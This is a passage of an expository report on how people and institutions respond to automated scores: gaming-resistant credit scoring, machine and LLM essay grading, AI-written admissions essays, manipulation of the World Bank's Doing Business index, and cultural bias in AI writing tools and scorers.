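calls. If *y* is the amount the person should receive, an ordinary model chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(*y* − α − β*x*₀)²

while the new method minimises the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + β/*c*))²

Faking makes scores less accurate because *c* differs between people. If faking were equally hard for everyone, everybody would make the same number of extra calls, and the scorer could correct for them by lowering α. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as people at the 10th. When a feature is easy to fake, these differences make it vary more for reasons unrelated to income, so the method usually gives it less weight.

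Some behaviors were much harder to change than others. The researchers estimated that paying one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. The table shows how these differences changed the score for income.

| Behaviour | Cost of faking (*c*) | Weight in the ordinary score (cents) | Weight in the new score (cents) |
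|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app classified them as having a particular trait. The researchers randomly decided which score each person faced and whether the person could see the formula. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their behaviour. An example formula in the study's 2026 appendix starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent and adds 5 for every 10 calls made. The next table gives the typical error in the app's payments across all the traits.

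| | Ordinary score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23%, while disclosing the new one instead limited the increase to about 9%. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed scores could be due to chance.

Among people who had to guess the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour across the scores went against what the score rewarded, while among people who could see it, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Hiding the formula did protect the ordinary score, but like the freelancers who experimented with a hidden rating, participants wasted effort on changes that could lower their pay.

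Björkegren and colleagues also used their data to simulate two common alternatives. The first, dropping every feature that is easy to fake, sometimes made predictions worse because some of those features carried useful information. The second was to keep retraining an ordinary model as people adapt. The retrained model did nearly as well as the new method after about four rounds, but then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than a model that had never been retrained.

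The experiment is good evidence that measuring how hard behavior is to fake can protect a score, but the scores were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, partly because the participants were similar to one another. Each formula used at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen, whereas a commercial lender may use hundreds. Nobody borrowed anything, so the experiment did not test whether such a score would reduce defaults. Neither the method nor the theory behind it offers a way to encourage people to become better borrowers.

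### Newer scores and language models

In July 2025 the regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO score, for loans they sell to the two companies. That November Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans assessed by its automated software, which uses many facts about a loan together. If lenders drop the minimum too, the jump at 620 should shrink, and a borrower with a score of 610 will have more reason to save for a larger deposit instead of trying to raise the score by ten points. But lenders may keep the old minimum out of habit.

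Language models could lead lenders to resume some of the checks they gave up. In the example of the $200 check, lenders did not check applicants above 620 because doing so cost slightly more than it saved. If a model could do the check for $2 by reading bank statements, employment records and a letter explaining a missed payment, it would be worthwhile to check almost everyone. But once models routinely read this material, applicants have a reason to prepare it for them. Applicants can have the letter rewritten in seconds, as jobseekers do with cover letters, but would find it harder to improve a bank statement without changing their spending or committing fraud.

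There is much less evidence on how loan applicants behave when they expect a language model to read their file than on how jobseekers do. Hiring experiments are a poor substitute because lenders can give little weight to what applicants write and rely instead on records from banks and employers. Researchers could test this directly by telling some real loan applicants that a model will read their documents, then comparing what they submit and whether they repay with the results for applicants who weren't told.

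### Safer borrowers and safer-looking ones

A rising score indicates a safer borrower when the easiest way to raise it is to do what the lender wants anyway. Payment history comes close to meeting this condition, because people can build a punctual record on their own accounts only by paying on time. The student borrowers who made fewer late payments had higher scores and were also better customers. Phone habits are at the other extreme, since making extra calls doesn't make anyone more able to repay a loan.

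Saving to qualify for a loan can improve a borrower's finances or only change how the account looks to a lender. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania cited by Björkegren and colleagues, qualifying for larger loans was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in mobile accounts. Money left in the account gives the borrower something to fall back on in a bad month, but depositing the same 1,000 shillings every Monday and withdrawing it every Tuesday only adds transactions. A score that counts deposits would still rate the person who does this as a better saver than someone who leaves the money in, while a score that uses the average balance would not.

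Even a credit score that borrowers earned honestly can understate their risk, if it was accurate only because lenders used to make other checks as well. Lenders could measure this by continuing to make full checks on a small random sample of applicants above the cut-off. They could also use data they already hold to test whether scores raised through someone else's account are misleading, by comparing default rates between people who reached the same score that way and people who reached it through their own payments.

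## How students and schools respond to machine-scored admissions

Like credit scoring, machine grading of essays was in wide use before language models. Testing companies had done it for years, and universities relied on the grades when they chose students.

### Graders that could not read

The best-known early essay-grading program is e-rater, owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces its method to Ellis Page, who in the 1960s distinguished the qualities a human grader cares about from stand-ins that a computer can count. Students with a large vocabulary tend to use uncommon words, for instance, so the share of uncommon words can stand in for vocabulary. Developers weighted the stand-ins so that their sum came as close as possible to the grades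 people had already given thousands of essays.

E-rater scored vocabulary by how rare and long the words were, and organisation by the number and average length of paragraphs. Long essays full of rare words scored well because the better writers of the training essays had written more and known more words. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the size of their bookshelves.

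In 2014 Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built a program called BABEL, which turned up to three keywords into about 500 words of grammatical nonsense. Because e-rater, ETS's scoring program, rewarded length, Perelman often shuffled two of these essays together. He then submitted 38 essays to ETS's GRE practice website. All of them scored between 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 received a 6, including one that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long.

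Nobody could have entered graduate school with an essay from the BABEL generator, because candidates could not run it in the exam room and e-rater gave only one of an essay's two scores on the real GRE (Perelman, *BABEL Generator*). ETS researchers responded by building a detector, described in Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, that separated BABEL essays from sincere ones without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human experts had already marked all 76 as unscorable or given them a 1.

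Almost no candidates submitted pure nonsense, but some may still have padded sensible essays. In an earlier ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and that a gibberish detector would miss a student who had memorised a long list of impressive words.

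Language models have mostly removed that weakness, because they can tell whether an essay answers the question. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had an LLM grade application essays on seven qualities, including clarity, response to the prompt and evidence of leadership. They weighted the seven grades to match the judgments of five admissions officers, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' scores. But an LLM's grades can shift when its developer releases a new version, and nobody can inspect its weights as they could inspect e-rater's short formula.

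### Where AI reads applications now

Universities describe their AI readers modestly. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) state that its model is "designed to confirm, not replace, the human reader's score" and that people make every admission decision. But the model's score helps determine whether a second person reads an essay, which happens only when it differs from the first reader's score by more than two points. When two people scored each essay, the limit was four points. The tighter limit should catch more disagreements, but if the model and the first reader make the same mistake, no second person will read the essay.

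According to Fortune (2025), the University of North Carolina says on its website that it "uses AI programs to provide data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. The statement does not specify how much the data points count. At the Zucker medical school, by contrast, the software's first sort determines which files the committee is likely to spend time on.

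Purdue University went further in 2026, replacing the human graders for an undergraduate summer research programme with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026, *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*). About 3,000 students applied, and basic requirements such as minimum grades reduced the pool to about 1,200. The model scored each remaining student's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on six criteria, with quotations to justify each score. Scoring them all took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

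Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the programme's coordinator, not the model, drew up the shortlist. But the coordinator worked through the applicants in order of their AI scores and finished in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds for each statement of 500 to 2,000 words. At that speed, the ranking must have largely determined who got a careful reading. The office did not formally compare the AI scores with human ones, but it did compare scores from three OpenAI models. These agreed closely on strong statements but typically differed by at least four points out of 18 on weak ones.

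English tests expose applicants in more countries to machine scoring than any other part of admissions. The ETS detector study included two tasks from an English exam that Perelman says is probably the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Pearson's PTE Academic and the Duolingo English Test, which universities in many countries accept, rely even more heavily on automated scoring. Many universities set a minimum English score, so a low mark can end an application before anyone reads the essays.

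### Whether essays are growing more alike

Students can now have a language model write their essays, whether a person or a machine will read them. In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025) compared essays from 30,000 applicants with essays by eight language models. The models' essays were far more alike than the students'. Telling a model an applicant's sex, race, home region or other background details did not make its essay read like the work of people from that background, so adding a few personal details to the request won't restore much variety.

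In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, both from sentence to sentence and from one applicant to the next. The changes were largest among applicants from minority groups. Other changes over the same period, such as new essay questions, could have contributed, but the researchers found the same pattern in controlled experiments when people used AI.

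Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, found another kind of convergence in 81,663 applications to one selective American university between 2020 and 2024. Poorer applicants, identified by their application fee waivers, had once differed from the rest in features such as word length and sentence complexity, but by 2024 the two groups' averages were almost the same. Some of this change happened before ChatGPT, and similar averages don't show that individual applicants write more alike. The change may even be good, since richer families have long paid essay coaches for polish that chatbots now provide for free.

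Lost variety matters more if unusual essays tend to come from strong students. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each human essay differed from the ideas that recur in essays by GPT-5-mini. Essays that differed more received higher creativity scores from an automatic scorer. Their writers also had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades, by 0.10 and 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference. These links are too weak to help an admissions officer judge any one applicant, but they are evidence against the view that AI removes only bad ideas.

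The same study found a weakness in automatic graders. Human essays that brought in new ideas got much higher automatic scores for creativity (a standardised slope of 0.67), but the link was close to zero among AI-written essays (0.05). Moon and colleagues offer an explanation in their study of personal statements, where human and AI raters both found the later essays more creative because the wording was more varied. Both mistook varied wording for varied ideas, much as e-rater mistook long words for a good vocabulary.

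### How human readers treat AI-written essays

Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the figure. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans.

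Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used AI did not benefit. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points compared with applicants who had similar records. Among essays of similar quality, the estimated penalty was 2.6 points. The typical AI user submitted 2.3 AI-written essays, for a total loss of between 3.5 and 6 points. The researchers controlled for roughly 400 facts about each applicant, but AI users may still have differed from other applicants in unrecorded ways.

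The programme ran no detection software, so any penalty for AI use could come only from readers' suspicions. In an experiment, its staff guessed better than chance which essays AI had written, and they gave lower ratings to the ones they suspected. But about 32% of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written were human work, according to the detector, so some honest writers probably got lower ratings because their essays sounded like AI.

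The penalty may also be uneven. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, an essay with strong signs of AI use was associated with 11% lower odds of advancing for most applicants and 22% lower odds for those with fee waivers. The estimates control for grades and test scores, but not for how well each student used the tool.

Using AI to score applications could remove this deterrent. When staff in the master's programme strongly suspected AI use, the LLM-based scores were below average, but the staff's own ratings were even lower relative to average. A university that replaced its staff with a model that scored such applications less harshly would give applicants more reason to let AI write for them.

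### What schools teach when a grader decides

Schools have a reason to teach whatever earns marks, just as law schools had a reason to seek higher test scores when those scores drove their rank. Perelman predicts that machine grading will force teachers to drill students in word lists and padded five-paragraph essays. The best related measurement comes from the GRE. ETS researchers found in 2012 that e-rater scored essays by candidates from mainland China over half a point higher on the six-point scale than human graders did, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations.

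They suggested that coaching schools might be the cause. These schools had students memorise long passages of good English to reproduce in the exam. A human reader would notice that the passage did not quite fit the question and mark it down, while e-rater would still score it well for grammar and structure. If that is right, the schools had taught students to raise the machine's score without writing better essays.

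The cause of the gap is uncertain, though its size is well established. Perelman points out that ETS's software caught only about 40% of mistakes with words such as "a" and "the", which native speakers of Mandarin often find difficult, so some of the gap could come from errors the software missed in essays by uncoached candidates. Comparing candidates who attended the schools with those who did not would separate the effect of coaching from that of missed errors.

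Students are coached for human graders too, but human graders can notice it. Around 1980, readers of a placement exam at Brooklyn College found a batch of essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

### Whether a broad rubric helps

An LLM can apply a rubric that covers much more than vocabulary and length, which should make it less worthwhile for students to drill narrow skills. Purdue's criteria include motivation for research, initiative and learning from setbacks, and memorizing a word list would not raise a student's scores on all of them. But by Kleinberg and Raghavan's reasoning, a broad rubric encourages real effort only if no easier activity raises the same scores.

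Purdue's old rubric asked human graders to look for qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". Its scoring model became more consistent once the office had replaced these with criteria anyone could check, such as whether the applicant mentions particular Purdue departments or staff, or names a type of graduate degree. These criteria are also easy to teach. If a statement would score 11 out of 18, two added sentences, one naming a professor and one naming a degree, might earn a point each without making the student any better prepared for research. That would raise the score to 13, which the office counted as high when it chose examples for the model.

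Other criteria reward things that take work, such as applying for competitive opportunities. Students who learn of such a criterion a year early may do the work and gain from it, while those who learn of it the night before can only claim to have done it.

Practice is also cheap. The office has published its rubric and code, and at the office's own costs an applicant could have GPT-5.2 grade 50 drafts for about a dollar. A broad AI rubric gives applicants less reason to use crude tricks such as padding, but a precise one gives schools a checklist to teach. Checking claims against transcripts and references would reward real work more than adding essay criteria would.

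### The case for machine readers

Defenders of AI readers compare them with human readers, who are also imperfect. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research showing that human grades vary with fatigue and the time of day. Their programme used to spend weeks recruiting graders, training them and reconciling their scores. Virginia Tech says its model brings earlier decisions, which matter to students comparing offers, without higher application fees.

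The master's programme supports a stronger argument for machine scoring than its defenders usually make. The programme's readers penalized applicants based on guesses that were often wrong, and an applicant's chances could depend on how suspicious their reader was. A model that applied only the written criteria would treat an honest but formal writer like everyone else.

Consistent scoring helps only if it is fair. ETS researchers found that the e-rater software gave African American candidates lower GRE essay scores than human graders did, and Perelman suggests that the software was better at spotting non-standard verb forms than at spotting many other errors. Perelman found no sign that ETS had corrected the difference.

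Some students object to machine scoring for a reason that greater accuracy would not resolve. "A big part of applying to a school is very personal," Katherine Woody, a student at Virginia Tech, told the local television station WSLS (2025). She said a human reader brings understanding, even if the review takes longer.

### From exams to applications

The evidence on coaching students to write for machine graders comes from exams, in which candidates write alone, under a time limit, and for a grader that coaches have had years to study. Applicants, by contrast, write their admissions essays at home over weeks, with any tool they like, and seldom see the rubric. Schools will probably coach applicants for AI readers too, but this is an inference from the exams.

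The studies show that many applicants use AI even where a programme forbids it, and that their ideas are becoming more alike. Machine readers probably did not cause either change. Human admissions officers read the master's applications, and the convergence between richer and poorer applicants was visible by the 2023–24 cycle, before Virginia Tech introduced its model. Goergen and colleagues found that people who imagined applying to a college described themselves as more analytical when the assessor was an AI, but these participants answered a questionnaire rather than writing essays.

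The master's programme overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 cycle because of the results Isley and colleagues showed it.

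## What happens when one standard is applied across countries

In the American master's programme, international applicants were much more likely than Americans to submit AI-written essays. Anyone who applies abroad has to meet another country's expectations, and AI models could apply one country's expectations in many others. No AI score has been used worldwide long enough to show how whole countries respond. The nearest precedent is Doing Business, a World Bank index that compared how easy it was to run a company in each country. Governments competed for high rankings in it for about 15 years.

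### What the index measured

The first Doing Business report had five indicators for 133 countries. The last had 12 for 190 countries, ten of which counted toward the overall ranking, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. The indicators measured how rules affected small and medium-sized firms, including how many days it took to register a company and how much it cost to enforce a contract. Fewer days and lower costs meant a better score. With few exceptions, the scores did not reflect a rule's benefits, so an environmental check that took two months lowered a country's score even if it prevented a flood.

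The World Bank's Doing Business index became a de facto standard. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) counted how often online media mentioned eight indices of business conditions between 2010 and 2017, and Doing Business received 65% of the mentions. An American aid agency used parts of it to decide which countries to fund. Several rival indices, including the World Economic Forum's, also used its data, so a government that preferred one of them was still judged partly on the Bank's assessments.

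### How governments organised themselves to climb

The Bank ranked countries to pressure them. "Once you start keeping score everyone wants to win," its staff wrote in 2005. Indonesia's president announced a plan to move from 109th place to 40th, and Russia aimed to go from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. In February 2008 Albania's government asked the Bank's reform unit to review a draft law on protecting investors, and the law passed unanimously a month later.

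By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 countries with committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Countries with committees climbed about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. But a government already determined to reform would also have been more likely to set up a committee. Nobody has a record of when each committee began, so the researchers could not compare the same country before and after it set one up.

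They also tested whether reform sped up once the Bank began ranking every country in 2006. Starting a business cost about 5% less than expected from the existing trend and took about 2% fewer procedures, but the statistical evidence for both was fairly weak. Waiting times and the capital a new company needed showed no clear break from the trend. The Bank had published scores for several years before it published ranks, which would make any sudden change harder to detect. As with the law schools, almost everyone was ranked, so there was no comparison group.

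Officials often said that a better rank would attract investment. To test whether rank influenced investors, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country, which were really India's. They told some that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. On a seven-point scale, those told it ranked 30th were 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing than those told it ranked 130th. People who saw no rank were nearly as willing as those told 30th, so a bad rank deterred investors more than a good one attracted them. The experiment shows that a rank can change an investor's opinion, but it did not test whether rank affects actual investment, and real investors know far more than four facts about a country.

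### India's climb

India rose in the ease of doing business index from 142nd place in 2014 to 63rd in the 2020 report, according to Swarajya's *Ease of Doing Business*. Narendra Modi had campaigned on the country's poor rank and, as prime minister, made improving it a national project. The industry department proposed 46 reforms that followed the index's components almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one and moved licence applications online. It also drew up a 98-point plan for the states, then ranked them on how well they complied.

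The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so the national rank could rise even if nothing changed for a firm in Kolkata. The state ranking countered this by giving officials elsewhere a reason to make the same reforms. It also spread the Bank's idea of a good business climate to places the Bank did not measure.

Part of India's climb came from changes in how the World Bank measured countries. In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had jumped from 130th to 100th and credited the country's "sustained reform focus". In the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018), Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa recalculated the ranks with a consistent method and found a rise of only five places. Sandefur told BloombergQuint that India would have moved from about 119th to 114th.

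When the Bank revised its measure of access to credit in 2014, it published that year's scores under both methods. India scored 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one. Sandefur and Wadhwa multiplied India's later credit scores by 1.25, the ratio of the two, so that the revision would not look like a change in India. Small differences in scoring mattered because many countries had similar scores, and adding new countries to the list also moved India's rank.

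A senior World Bank official replied, in a post published by the Center for Global Development, that the new indicators improved the index and that the Bank discouraged comparing ranks over time. That is a fair defence of the new indicators, but it doesn't justify a press release about a 30-place jump. Sandefur accepted that India had made real reforms.

India's written rules did change, but its rank is poor evidence of how much easier business became for Indian firms, because Doing Business mostly measured formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 study that compared the index with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found the two largely unrelated. Firms in some countries with poor ranks for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in better-ranked countries. Doshi and colleagues deliberately make no judgment about whether the reforms that the index inspired were good.

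### When the assessor changes the score

Governments could also complain to the people who produced the index. In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was important to the negotiations. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms, but the draft of the next report ranked it 85th.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what happened next. According to the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, first asked how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's. China would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons. Staff next considered using only the better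 of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but applying that rule to every country would have lifted China's competitors too. Finally they looked for changes to individual data points that they could defend and that would not affect other countries. Three changes raised China's score by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th place.

The lawyers concluded that pressure from Georgieva and an adviser had led to the changes. Georgieva told Devex, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings" (*World Bank Scraps Doing Business Rankings Due to Data Irregularities*). The lawyers did not accuse Chinese officials of doing anything improper.

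Two years later, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. They also kept Azerbaijan off the list by withholding credit for some of its reforms. With the correct data, Azerbaijan would have been in the top ten, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the index covered. Most of the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed raised this conflict of interest, and some described being lobbied by colleagues who advised the governments in question. A company that sold employers a hiring score and sold applicants training to raise their scores would have the same conflict.

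Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, after the manager many of them feared had left. In December the World Bank (2020) published corrections and still planned to issue the next report. On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) closed Doing Business. The method had been public for years, and outsiders such as Sandefur had used it to find weaknesses in the ranking. But they could not see that staff had picked the higher-scoring of two defensible readings of a Chinese law, which came to light only because employees were willing to complain.

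### What the replacement does differently

The World Bank's new index, Business Ready or B-READY, covered 50 economies in its first edition in October 2024 and 101 in the December 2025 edition. Its *General Methodology* lists ten topics, from setting up a business to insolvency. Each topic score is the average of three parts: the quality of the regulations, the public services that support them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. Much of the evidence for the third part comes from surveys of firms.

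This design reduces the reward for changing laws without changing practice. If a country gains 30 points for regulation by rewriting its laws, but its services and practice stay the same, its topic score rises by only 10. The difference between law and practice is large in some areas. In the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* on business premises, public services score far below the quality of regulation.

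B-READY also includes workers' rights and recognises that regulation can do good, according to the Inquirer's *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*. The Bank publishes the detailed data so that others can reproduce the results. It scores countries against a fixed scale, so one country's score can rise without lowering another's, just as every restaurant in Los Angeles could earn an A. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* sorts economies into groups.

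People still use the results to rank countries, and governments still want to move up, although the new index may well have removed some of the easy ways to do so. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence* reports that the Philippines came 53rd out of 101 and that its government wants to reach the top 20%.

### Universities that buy what a ranking counts

International university rankings have produced a cruder form of gaming. The Shanghai ranking, which began in 2003, bases 20% of a university's score on how many highly cited researchers it has. In 2011 the journal Science reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering such researchers about $72,000 a year for part-time posts. In return, the researchers would spend a week or two a year on campus and add the university to their entry in the list of highly cited researchers. More than 60 had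 signed contracts. In 2014 U.S. News ranked the university seventh in the world for mathematics.

Some of these visitors may have helped local researchers, but either way the university got credit for citations they had earned elsewhere. The Shanghai ranking later began to count only a researcher's main employer. That made the tactic more expensive, but in 2023 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that Saudi universities were paying scientists in Spain to name them as their main employer.

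Rankings can also influence the language in which academics publish. The databases used to count papers and citations contain mostly English-language journals, so a Brazilian historian who writes in Portuguese for Brazilian readers adds little to a university's score. A university that wants to rise in the rankings has a reason to reward that historian for writing in English, even if fewer of the people who need the work will read it.

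### How AI suggestions changed Indian writing

Governments and universities knew about the rankings and chose how to respond. An AI writing tool can push people towards a foreign standard without any ranking, as Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

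A random group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed and could accept each one with a single key. The researchers did not tell the model to be American, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the texts were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. They also trained a simple program to predict whether an Indian or an American had written each text.

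| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most relevant to job applications, and they mentioned no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's nationality. Since Indians wrote 55% of the emails in the AI group, a program that always guessed "Indian" would have been right almost as often as the trained program.

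AI moved writing mostly towards American style. Indians who used it wrote more like unaided Americans (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations), while Americans who used it moved about half as far towards unaided Indian writing (0.12). The tool reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, so corrected grammar does not explain the change. Without AI, Indians used a narrower range of words than Americans did, and AI removed that difference.

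Some of the content changed as well. One Indian writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who used AI wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Sushi was the favourite food in three of the Indian essays written with AI and none of those written without it, but there are too few essays to tell whether the tool changed what people chose to write about.

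The sample was small for the other results too. The similarity figures come from thousands of pairs of texts, but the same 118 people wrote all of them, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But the Indian participants had nothing to gain from sounding American, and they still accepted more of the suggestions than Americans did. AI supplied 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans. Someone who believed that a foreign employer preferred this style might accept even more.

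### How models score people from other countries

That belief may be correct. In the 2025 study *Invisible Filters*, Pooja Rao and colleagues asked language models to score transcripts of job interviews with 100 people in Britain and 100 in India. The Indian transcripts got lower scores, even with identifying details removed, and the gap was linked to features such as sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region made no significant difference. The two sets of interviews were with different people, so some of the gap could reflect how well they answered. But AI suggestions changed the range of vocabulary in Indian writing, so an Indian applicant might raise their score just by accepting the suggestions.

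Dialect can matter within one country too. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature that language models matched people with less prestigious jobs when their words were in African American English rather than standard American English, even though the models weren't told anyone's race.

Machine scorers sometimes favour candidates from outside the country that built them. ETS's e-rater gave candidates from mainland China higher marks than human graders did, perhaps because their coaching schools had learned what it scored highly. The same score therefore meant different things for different groups, which is a problem for anyone who ranks the groups together.

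Qualifications raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model has learned from American careers that students who take six years over a four-year degree tend to struggle at work. In Nigeria, strikes by lecturers have often closed public universities for months, including eight months in 2022, so a late degree there may have nothing to do with the student's ability. A recruiter in Lagos would know this. A model might also point it out if asked, but a score trained on American outcomes would still count the extra years against a Nigerian applicant. Employers could check for this by comparing how well people with the same score do at work in each country.

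### The case for a common scorer

Local recruiters can also misjudge applicants from other countries. A hiring manager in Chicago who has never heard of the University of Ibadan may pass over its best graduate for an average one from a familiar college nearby. A language model has at least been trained on text about both universities. A test can leave out where applicants studied, as the pymetrics games did by scoring only how people played. People who move abroad also usually leave their credit history behind, so a score that lenders in both countries accepted would save a reliable borrower from having to build a new one.

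A common scorer can therefore do most for people whose records are good but unfamiliar. It can do less for people whose strengths do not appear in the data, and it can create new disadvantages. At pymetrics, for instance, the pass rate for Asian applicants to some positions was low enough to fail the four-fifths test. To find out whether a model helps foreign applicants overall, an employer could have the model and its usual recruiters rate the same foreign and local applicants, hire some whom only the model or only the recruiters rated highly, and compare their job performance.

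### Whether domestic models would judge differently

A government that objects to a foreign standard could encourage employers to use domestic models. A model trained on Nigerian careers could learn what a late degree means in Nigeria. Foreign models can also adjust to some extent. GPT-4o began to make Indian suggestions once a writer's text had an Indian context, though often late. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested, and some kept getting Western names after they had begun to type an Indian one.

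A model built in another country may still make the same judgments. Bone and colleagues tested models from companies in four countries, and post-training had made most of them biased against older applicants. Similarly, India's central government ranked the country's states itself, but it did so with the Bank's help and to improve India's place in the Bank's index. A domestic model could import a foreign standard in the same way if developers trained it on the output of foreign models or tuned it to do well on foreign tests.

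Domestic models also do little for people who apply abroad, because the employer or university chooses which model scores the application. They could make applying harder if an applicant has to learn one style for jobs at home and another for jobs elsewhere.

### Governments have options that applicants lack

Doing Business rated governments, which could change what it measured by passing a law. They could also ask the Doing Business team for help, and the team received more than 160 queries from countries in one year. China could raise its complaints with the World Bank's president. A nurse in Manila who gets a score of 0.48 from a foreign hospital's software can do none of these things and may not know that the score exists.

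The index's method was also public, so reform committees could gain nearly twice as many places from each reform. Applicants assessed by an AI scorer seldom know its rules, so they are more likely to guess, as the freelancers with a secret rating did. To game the scorer as precisely as governments gamed the index, someone would have to study it over many applications. Training companies, universities and recruitment agencies could do that, and a ministry that wanted more of its citizens to find work abroad might pay them to. National laws on AI assessment may give applicants some of the information they lack.

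For these reasons, Doing Business is better evidence about how institutions will respond to an international AI standard than about how individuals will. It shows governments reorganising their work around a foreign measure and an assessor distorting that measure under pressure. The writing experiment shows people shifting towards American style in short texts that nobody was scoring. The claim that AI scorers will make applicants around the world write alike, study the same subjects or give up on qualifications that only local employers understand is still an extrapolation. Researchers could begin to test it by following applicants in several countries where employers adopt the same scorer at different times, and comparing what applicants study and submit before and after.

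## Whether rules and design can change how people respond

How people adapt to a scorer depends on what they gain from a higher score and what they think will raise it. Employers can reduce the benefit of polishing an application by consulting more judges or by giving less weight to small differences in score. They can also correct applicants' wrong guesses by telling them what raises a score. Governments can require some of these measures, although most laws on AI assessment have other aims.

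### More than one route to a job

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue that a fair contest is not enough if everyone has to enter the same one. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives all its rewards to warriors, who are chosen in a competition at age 16. Warriors' children win more often because they eat better and get coaching. If every child grew up in the same warrior academy, the competition would be fairer, but a child with a talent for writing would still have to spend years training as a warrior.

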